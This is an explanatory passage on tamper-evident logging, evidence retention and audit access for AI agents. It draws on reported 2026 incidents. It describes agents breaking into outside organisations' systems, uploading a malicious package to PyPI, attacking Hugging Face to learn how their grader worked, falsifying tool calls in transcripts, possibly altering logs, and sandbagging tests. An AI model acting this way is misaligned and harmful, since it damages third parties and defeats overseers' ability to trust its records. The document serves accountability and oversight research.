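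The drawback of the safer design is that the agent has to stop when the recorder fails. The alternative is to let the call through and mark it as unchecked. A sensible rule would depend on the action, since a £4,800 payment to a supplier can wait an hour, while a search of the importer's own catalogue needn't stop. Recording first also means that an entry shows the call was permitted, but not that it was completed. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests got no answer but still left a record, and 4,548 answers arrived after the agent software would have stopped waiting. An auditor therefore needs a second entry for the result.

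A second record also gives thieves another copy of sensitive data to steal. NIST's authors note that companies often leave access keys readable in logs, and a gateway sees the credentials for every tool it protects. Zhao's answer is to keep only the fields that the verdict requires and to limit who can read them and for how long. In the email example, the gateway records a fingerprint of each attachment, a short code computed from its contents. The auditor can confirm that two records refer to the same document without the gateway having to store it. (This works less well for short items such as account numbers, because a thief can compute the fingerprint of every possible number. A secret key in the calculation prevents that.)

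An investigator cannot explain unexpected behaviour from a record this sparse, and so still needs the agent software's full log. An auditor can compare that log with the gateway's short record to find any payments missing from the log. The importer can therefore keep the sensitive details in the full log alone, without asking the auditor to trust that it is complete.

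## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

Marlow Timber complained six weeks after the payment, which left plenty of time for someone to edit a log. If the importer runs both the agent software and the gateway, one employee may be able to change both logs so that they agree. Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims companies commonly make about their agents. A company that says this is promising several things, and each needs a different safeguard.

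| Property of a record | How it could fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| It was true when written | The software logs an account ending 2291 when the money went to 6604 | A record made by someone else, such as the bank |
| It has not changed since | An employee changes 6604 to 2291 a month later | Hash chain with outside deposits; write-once storage |
| Nobody has removed it | An employee deletes the payment entry | The same methods; a copy held elsewhere |
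| It belongs to a complete set | The software never logged a second payment | Sequence numbers, heartbeats, outside records |

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input records one payment or a year of payments. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an account number in the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

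A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on every entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose an employee edits the second of three entries so that the payment appears to have gone to the right account. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

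| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier record: account ends 2291 | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| 2. Paid £4,800 to account ending ~~6604~~ 2291 | 47ab | d093 |
| 3. Bank replied "accepted" | e25d | 19f6 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If the employee replaces 47ab with d093, entry 3 fails the check instead, because its hash, e25d, was calculated partly from 47ab. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards.

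Anyone who controls the whole log can alter entries and recompute the hashes in moments, because the hash function is public. The chain will then be valid but contain a false history. Digital signatures would stop an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not the company, which has the key.

A chain can also miss changes at its end. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed every swap of neighbouring entries, but it missed an edit or deletion of the final event because no later hash depended on it. The records missing in Shaw's crash tests were also the newest, so the shortened chain still passed.

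### Depositing hashes outside the company

The importer could send its latest hash to an outside party every midnight. The recipient would store 32 bytes a day and learn nothing about the payments. Six weeks later, an auditor could recompute the chain up to the midnight after the Marlow Timber payment and compare the final hash with the recipient's copy. The importer could still rebuild its own chain, but it would no longer match that copy.

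Depositing a hash protects entries only against changes made after the deposit. If the payment went out at 10:14 and an employee edited the entry at four that afternoon, the midnight hash would cover the edited version. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that an agent producing one event a second would have about 17 minutes of unprotected entries if it deposited a hash every 1,000 events, and ten seconds if it deposited one every ten events. They published their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Depositing a hash every 100 events would cost a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

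If a company sends a hash of its log to a timestamping authority, the authority signs the hash together with the current time, under a standard called RFC 3161. This proves that the log existed by then, so the company can't write it months later and backdate it. But the company could get timestamps for two versions of its log and later produce the more convenient one. To prevent that, it has to send its hashes to a recipient that accepts only one per log for each period and shows everyone the same one.

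Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain because parties who never agreed on an intermediary can all check it. They accept that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who chose an auditor in advance. A regulator could name the intermediary in its rules, which would remove most of the blockchain's advantage. Another department of the operator's own company would not be suitable because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that the operator runs for itself still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

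Deposits would also have helped METR, which could not rule out that agents had altered their message board in the week before OpenAI copied it. Hourly hashes of the board, stored beyond the agents' reach, would have let METR check whether anyone had changed the older messages.

### Merkle trees

To check one payment against a midnight hash, the auditor needs every entry between that payment and midnight, including payments to other suppliers. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without seeing the others. The method is well established, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces related timestamping techniques back to 1991.

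For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, pairs those to get two, and combines those into a single hash called the root. The company deposits the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry belongs to the log with that root. To prove that entry 3 belongs, the company supplies the hash for entry 4, the hash for entries 1–2 and the hash for entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

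A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the whole earlier version, in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and the auditor has both roots. The company supplies one hash for entries 1–4, one for entries 5–6 and one for entries 7–8. The first two combine to give Monday's root, and all three combine to give Tuesday's. If the company had altered entry 2 on Monday night, it could not find hashes that produced both roots. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

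An inclusion proof also lets a company limit what it discloses. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry's contents have their own encryption key, so an auditor examining three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This limit holds only while the company cooperates in good faith, because anyone who obtains the master key for a batch, for example through a subpoena, can read the entire batch. If the company has lost the contents, the hash can show that they once existed but can't be used to recover them.

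### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses Merkle trees to log certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certification authority vouching that the site is genuine. A careless or hacked authority might issue such a certificate to a criminal. Certificate Transparency, described by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *RFC 9162*, makes this detectable by putting certificates in public logs, which now hold billions of them.

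An authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp. Independent monitors regularly collect the new entries, so a bank can spot a certificate for its website that it never requested. Anyone who has a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, that is evidence that it has not operated correctly.

The designers intended browsers to eventually reject certificates that don't appear in a log. This gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, which hashing alone cannot do. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a bank that refuses any payment instruction that lacks proof of a log entry.

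A dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log, each internally valid. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither hash chains nor Merkle trees exposed a second version of the log until the researchers compared it with the published roots.

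The other difficulty is privacy, because web certificates are public while an agent's log may contain salaries and bank details. Monitors who see only roots could check that a developer makes its deposits on time and never rewrites earlier entries, but someone with access to the contents would still have to look for suspicious payments.

### Write-once storage and rule 17a-4

Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or erased, rather than revealing changes afterwards. American stockbrokers have long used it because rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for years required them to keep any electronic records in this format.

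The SEC's amendments to the rule took effect on 3 January 2023, and brokers had to comply from 3 May. Brokers may still use write-once storage, but the SEC now also accepts a system that can recreate an original record after someone modifies or deletes it. That system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail, which has to include every modification and deletion, according to a comparison by FINRA (2022), the body that supervises most brokers. The amendments also ended the duty to notify the supervising body before adopting an electronic system, according to the SEC's guide for brokers.

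The audit-trail option would suit AI logs that need corrections or redactions, because an examiner could see both the original and the change. But it protects only the records the broker has stored, and neither option ensures that those records are true.

The SEC may change its recordkeeping rules again. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had two proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, which helps determine which communications a broker must keep.

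### Hardware that attests which software ran

An auditor may also need to know which program wrote the log. Some processors can show this through a process called attestation. The processor hashes the program loaded into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs the hash with a key that it protects. The auditor compares the signed hash with that of a version that experts have reviewed. If the two match, the auditor knows that the reviewed program ran and doesn't have to trust the company's description of it.

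*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, uses this hardware to protect the signing keys of its recording programs. Someone who took over the rest of the server should therefore be unable to sign a rebuilt log. The programs record calls to the model and to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks.

Attestation could also help an auditor check whether a developer serves the public the same private model that it gave to testers. If the signed hash covered the model's weights, the auditor could compare the two models without seeing the weights.

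The guarantee applies only to the attested machine, so a developer could run the same agent on another server without the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn of stolen attestation keys and of leaks outside the protected area. They leave this hardware to future work, so their measurements don't include its overhead.

### What these methods cost for AI agents

Three systems from 2026 give a sense of the overhead. Their developers each tested them on a single computer.

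| System | Protection | Measured cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle trees, roots on a blockchain | About 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for a plain log; 512 bytes against 272 | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Zhang | Merkle tree | Up to about 1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions a second | Someone with full control of the computer can rebuild the tree |
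| Shaw | Hash chain in a database, with signed Merkle roots at intervals | About 13 milliseconds per entry; about 77 entries a second per chain | A dishonest administrator can delete entries that no signed root covers yet |

Hashing takes little time. In the first system, most events took about 48 microseconds, though preparing a blockchain deposit after every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system built for agents on personal computers, which records each action in a database and updates the tree before returning a receipt. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was only 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to generate because the program first read every stored hash, a step that better software could avoid.

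Shaw's system is slowest mainly because it handles each customer's entries one at a time and waits for the database to save each one. Sixteen programs wrote about 77 entries a second to a single chain, and 215 when they wrote to separate chains. Only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds per entry were spent waiting for the disk. Most of the rest was spent communicating with the database and preparing the entry.

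If a developer splits its log into many chains for speed, an auditor must check that the developer has handed over all of them.

### False entries and missing ones

Cryptography can protect log entries against undetected changes, but it cannot show whether the entries are true or whether any events went unlogged.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's software and made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. A hash chain would also have preserved the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified in their transcripts.

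Zhang's system has a similar limit by design. When an agent runs a program, the agent reports the result, and the system checks the report's format but not whether the output exists. The system also doesn't log actions it blocks. In one test, it recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. Omitting blocked actions keeps the log short, but an investigator might learn more from the agent's failed attempts than from its permitted actions.

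Zhao's proof about unlogged actions also applies to sealed logs. If an agent leaves an unapproved email out of its log, the signatures and deposited hashes are the same as if it had never sent the email. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four.

### Numbers, heartbeats and outside records

Sequence numbers can reveal that an entry is missing. If the log contains payments 311, 312 and 314, the auditor knows to ask about 313. For this reason, *HANSARD* gives each recording point its own number series.

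The number has to come from something the agent software doesn't control. If the software numbers only the entries it writes, the series will have no gaps however much it leaves out. A counter at the bank would be much better, because it would advance with every instruction the bank received. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that when one trusted counter numbers every action, its last number is the total number of actions.

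Sequence numbers don't reveal that someone has cut off the end of a log, since entries 311 to 314 look complete whether or not 315 ever existed. Heartbeats, which are entries the recorder makes at fixed times even when nothing has happened, help to detect this. One might read "10:15, running, last payment 315". If an outside party has received that heartbeat and the log ends at payment 314, the auditor knows that at least one entry is missing. If the heartbeats stop, the auditor knows when the recorder stopped reporting, but may not be able to tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown. Someone outside the company has to watch for late heartbeats, because otherwise the operator could delay them without consequence.

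If a rule lets actions proceed while the recorder is down, the agent software can save a marker before each one. When Shaw crashed different parts of a system set up this way, every action left a normal record, a marker or both. Sixty-five left both because the normal record arrived late, so an auditor who added the number of records to the number of markers would have counted those actions twice.

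Two-way matching between the log and an outside record, such as the bank's, is still the only way to detect a payment made by a route the recorder doesn't cover.

Where logs share no numbering, an auditor can instead estimate how many actions are missing from the overlap between logs, as in the March payments example. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tested a method of this kind on logs that lost entries by themselves. Of 300 planned runs, 23 were excluded because of data problems. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277 runs (97%), or 90% of all planned runs if the excluded ones count as failures.

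The method needed a record of how things stood when the agent finished. With only the two activity logs, the method's range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. An auditor who can get one more record should therefore ask for evidence of the outcome, such as the bank's ledger, rather than another activity log.

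## How long to keep evidence, and how to preserve it after an incident

A deposited hash can't restore a log entry that the company has deleted. Whether the entry survives depends on the retention period and any preservation duty. The retention period ends on a date that anyone can calculate in advance. A preservation duty has no fixed end and covers only the records relevant to a particular incident or investigation.

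A preservation duty can save only the records that still exist when it takes effect, which depends on the retention period. The developer had deleted its 30-day copy before Marlow Timber complained, so even an immediate court order would have come too late.

### How long incidents stay hidden

The retention period should therefore depend on discovery lag, the time between an event and someone recognising it as a problem. For AI agents this lag can be many months, as Anthropic found when it searched its own records in 2026.

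Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic staff had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

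Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic had already found the January incident before this wider search, while preparing evidence for an outsider.

A six-month retention period, the EU AI Act's minimum for some logs, would have expired before anyone found the break-in, even if it happened on the last day of January. The records also had to remain available after a first search failed.

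One incident can't establish the right retention period for a whole industry. A company can't work it out from the incidents it finds in its own logs either, because it will already have deleted the records of those that take longest to notice. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, every incident it finds by searching them will be less than 30 days old, and its staff may conclude that 30 days is long enough.

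The retention period also has to give outsiders time to react. OpenAI dates the first administrator access to its package server to 26 June 2026, 38 days before state officials asked it to preserve its records. Under a 30-day rule, roughly the first week of evidence would have been lost by then, unless OpenAI had already suspended deletion.

### What it takes to re-run an incident

Logs record what an agent did. To find out why, an investigator may need to put the same model back in the same situation and change one thing. Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents after re-running parts of the transcripts this way. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After the re-runs, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

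In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Researchers restarted the model from the point just before it committed to this plan and edited the evidence it saw. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

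Another of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. In most re-runs it carried on attacking, so its restraint may have been luck, even though the original transcript looks reassuring on its own.

These experiments needed much more than logs:

| What to keep | What it can help establish | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage of training) | Whether this version tends to behave this way | In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30% |
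| Prompts and settings | Whether different instructions would have prevented the behaviour | A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs if it came last, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Agent software | Whether the scaffolding influenced the model | Mythos 5 became more willing to admit possible harm after its software condensed the earlier part of the run |
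| Tool versions and replies | What the model saw | Anthropic had a Claude model imitate the tools' replies, which may have made the re-runs less realistic |
| Test environment | Whether the agent broke out or someone had left a route open | A misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's tests to the internet |
| Grading code | Whether the test rewarded cheating | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how their grader worked |
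| Relevant training data | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause |

Several organisations may hold these items. An outside partner built all the environments in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, so a preservation duty that covered only Anthropic could have missed those environments. Some of an agent's surroundings can't be preserved. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and nobody can restore the internet as it stood that day. The best substitute is the agent's record of each reply it received.

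Storing a model is a modest expense for a company that can afford to train it. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Securing the stored copy is harder, because a dangerous model is worth stealing. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which preserved the evidence but prevented investigators from accessing it.

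### Repairs that destroy evidence

Engineers responding to an incident want to remove the attacker and restore the service. The quickest way is often to wipe the affected machines and reinstall them from clean copies. This also erases the attacker's files and running programs, and any logs on those machines. When OpenAI replaced its overloaded package server on 6 July, the agents' earlier messages disappeared from the board that METR later examined.

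Waiting for investigators would be worse if the attack were still going on. But containing an attack and repairing the damage are separate jobs, and most of the copying can happen between them. A sensible order of work would be:

1. Cut the agents' network routes and cancel their credentials, but leave the machines switched on.
2. Suspend automatic deletion, both inside the company and at its suppliers.
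3. Copy what a shutdown would erase, such as the contents of memory and the list of running programs.
4. Copy the disks and shared servers, hash the copies and send the hashes to someone outside the company.
5. Set aside the exact model, prompts, agent software, test environment and grading code.
6. Rebuild from clean copies, and write down every change.

The first two steps can take minutes. Copying ten terabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, but many cloud services can take a snapshot, which captures the state of a disk almost at once and copies the data in the background. If the attack continues through a route that nobody can close, the engineers should switch the machines off and record what they lost by doing so.

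This sequence works only if someone realises there has been an incident. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages when the package server crashed on 4 July. It would be safer to always take a snapshot before rebuilding a machine that agents have used, whatever the suspected cause of the problem.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including anything on the attack, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and staff concerns about the safety of testing. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General (2026)), and California's attorney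 general has served one too, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

The letter was a request, not a court order, but it still had legal force. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and OpenAI could hardly claim not to expect one after receiving such a letter. The attorneys general warned of "spoliation sanctions", penalties for losing or destroying evidence.

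A subpoena goes further because a court can enforce it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to hand over all relevant documents it controls, wherever it keeps them, and to answer questions in writing. OpenAI may withhold legally privileged material but must list each item and explain why it is withheld. It must also preserve everything relevant and report any loss immediately.

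When documents no longer exist, the state can demand only a description of each one and an account of who destroyed it, when, how and why. An investigator can use those answers to detect a cover-up, but not to reconstruct an agent's reasoning at action 67. A subpoena also can't recover a timestamp that no software recorded.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also limits the penalties for losing electronic evidence. A federal court can act only if the company should have been preserving the evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace it. The court may tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that deleted its logs on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, has not broken this duty to preserve evidence.

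The demand for documents is also poorly suited to agents' records. Alabama's default format is a separate letter-size image of each page, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. A transcript of two million words would fill about 4,000 pages at 500 words a page, and an investigator couldn't re-run any of it from images. The attorney general's office can agree to another format, and it should do so for transcripts.

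### How aviation does it

In the United States, airliners must carry recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, and airlines must preserve them from the moment of an accident, without waiting for a written request. The current federal rule, in eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, applies to the operator of any aircraft in a reportable accident or incident. The operator must preserve the wreckage and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including the recorders' contents, until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody or releases them (CustomsMobile's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*).

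Before the Board arrives, the rule allows people to move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage. If possible, they must first record its position with sketches, notes and photographs, according to FindLaw's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*. The operator must keep its internal documents about the accident until the Board says otherwise.

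An equivalent rule for AI would start the duty to preserve evidence at a defined event, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's systems, and would let an outside body take custody of the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept custody of the evidence throughout.

Aviation's retention periods would be far too short for AI records, though, because an agent's break-in may leave no visible damage for months. A flight data recorder needs to keep only the last 25 hours, because people usually notice a crash straight away. Even in aviation, the two-hour period for cockpit sound proved too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder, and it recorded over the event. Congress extended the requirement to 25 hours that year and gave airlines about six years to refit existing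 aircraft.

### Privacy and the New York Times order

Customers' conversations with AI systems contain medical worries, business plans and legal advice, and a company can't leak conversations it has deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

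Neither principle sets a number of days. A company that keeps logs to investigate agents' misconduct could justify the retention period with evidence that such misconduct takes seven months to surface, but not by saying that the logs might be useful one day. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can keep data that it needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. An American court order does not by itself create that kind of legal obligation.

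A copyright case in New York showed that preservation and privacy can conflict sharply. The New York Times and other news organisations accused OpenAI of training its models on their articles and letting ChatGPT reproduce them. They wanted users' conversations, including deleted ones, as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang (2025), *In re OpenAI*).

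The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with Zero Data Retention.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days and would take months of engineering work. It had already offered the news organisations a sample of the tens of billions of conversations it kept in the ordinary course of business. It also argued that they had no evidence that deleted chats were more likely to contain copied articles. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might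 be infringing copyright.

OpenAI was right about the lack of evidence, but only the deleted chats could have supplied it. A random sample of them would have been enough to find out whether they differed from retained chats. Suppose one in 1,000 retained chats contains a copied article. If deleted chats are no different, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 such chats, give or take 20. A count of 200 would show that deletion was removing relevant evidence. OpenAI could have removed names from the sample before anyone read it.

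The two sides eventually agreed to a narrower duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations.

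OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025. The April start makes sense because chats that users deleted in mid-April would not yet have been permanently removed by 13 May. The Times had sued in December 2023, so the order came too late to save more than a year of deleted chats. Surviving logs can be valuable. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Tests of today's ChatGPT could not show how it behaved without the filter.

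### The dispute over zero retention

The 2025 order did not affect customers with Zero Data Retention because, as OpenAI told them, the company had never stored their data. Even an immediate preservation demand to the developer cannot recover such conversations.

Anthropic tried to end this arrangement for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it required 30 days' retention, even for business customers who previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, and reviewers could not alter the log of who had viewed flagged ones.

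The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). They didn't. On 19 August OpenAI reaffirmed zero retention for its frontier models, relying on its automated checks instead. Within two weeks Anthropic had changed course. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. (Willing also wrote that storing the data violated GDPR requirements. That is too sweeping, since the GDPR contains no general ban on keeping business data for 30 days.)

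Anthropic's default retention period is still thirty days, but its *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for their own internal applications. A new system will eventually replace this option. Under *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for misuse, and any alerts go to the customer's staff.

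That is better for outside investigators than having no records, but it moves control of the evidence from the developer to the customer. If a furniture importer's agent broke into a rival's systems, the importer would receive the alert and hold the key to the evidence. OpenAI's version also lets customers choose whether to share content for an investigation (OpenAI). Investigators would have to identify the customer and then send their preservation demand to that customer.

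### Keeping evidence without exposing customers

Much of the evidence in this year's incidents came from internal tests, which contain few customers' conversations. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for deleting those transcripts quickly. (It still matters somewhat, because the agents sometimes stole personal data. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records in bulk.) Different kinds of record can have different retention periods, as in this illustrative scheme:

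| Records | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full customer conversations | 90 days | They reveal the most about people, but a complaint may take six weeks |
| Short records of agents' actions | 3 years | They contain little personal detail |
| Internal test and training transcripts | 2 years | Anthropic's January incident took at least six months to surface |
| Models, environments and grading code | As long as the transcripts that depend on them | Nobody can re-run the transcripts otherwise |
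| Flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest | 2 years | Some problems become clear only later |

The scheme would have kept the Marlow Timber evidence and Anthropic's January transcripts. It would probably lose a single unflagged customer conversation that caused trouble after four months, since the random sample would have only a 1% chance of including it. Random sampling is better at preserving evidence of widespread behaviour. If 700 agents had all behaved the same way, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

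Redaction reduces the harm from a leak, but it can remove evidence along with the personal details. If software blanks out every account number, nobody can see that the invoice and the supplier record listed different account numbers. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as "account A" for 6604 and "account B" for 2291, keeps the mismatch visible. But the GDPR still treats the relabelled data as personal while someone holds the list that reverses the substitution. A redacted transcript is also unreliable for re-runs, since small changes to the text can alter what a model does. It would be better to keep the original for a limited time under strong protection and redact the copies that go to outsiders.

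Encryption with a split key can supply that protection. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 5 at each step, so it passes through 12, 17 and 22. The developer gets the first of these points, the customer the second and an independent custodian the third. Any two of them can redraw the line and trace it back to 7, but one cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use huge numbers and slightly different arithmetic so that one share reveals nothing. The developer could read the conversations only with the customer's or the custodian's share, so the customer could not block an investigation that the other two supported.

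The developer and the customer could still read the records together without telling anyone, so the scheme needs a log of every use of the key. The scheme protects only against reading, so whoever stores the encrypted file can still delete it. The custodian should therefore hold a copy.

The remaining option is to restrict who gets zero retention. Both companies already require approval. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep conversations that its software flags and let staff read them. It must notify the customer first, and it can't recover conversations from before the notice.

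A condition that applied from the start would work better. A developer could offer zero retention only to customers that keep equivalent records themselves for a fixed period, agree to honour preservation demands, and can identify who used the model. A large bank could meet those terms easily. A small law firm might need to pay a custodian to store its encrypted records, and a reseller that doesn't know its own users would not qualify. Anthropic's experience suggests that if only one developer imposed such terms, it would lose customers to competitors.

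## What auditors need access to

Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs. They wanted auditors to also have "white-box" access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

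Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for outside-the-box access in particular. The break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, when outsiders could not query the agents.

### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the furniture importer's invoice agent would pay a fraudster. With access only to the released model, the auditor can send it 1,000 test invoices with altered bank details. If the agent catches all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about three in 1,000. (After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.) But this result applies only to invoices like those tested, and only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If the agent refuses a task, the auditor can't tell whether the model couldn't do it, wouldn't do it, or was blocked by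 a separate filter.

The developer can go further by switching off the filters and showing the auditor the raw chain of thought. The auditor can then measure what the model could do if a filter failed, and can see whether the model's reasoning mentions being in a test. Training can make that reasoning misleading. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR therefore asked how much pressure training had put on the models' chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

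With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the model's answer, and so find invoices that fool it much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This helps expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. If a model fails a task but succeeds after training on too few examples to teach it the skill, it probably had the ability all along. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning, partly because the company hadn't tried to bring out that ability with further training.

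An auditor doesn't need a copy of a model's weights to run tests on them. Casper and colleagues suggested that a company could run the auditor's code on its own servers and return the results. But even with full access to the weights, researchers can't yet reliably determine a model's goals from them.

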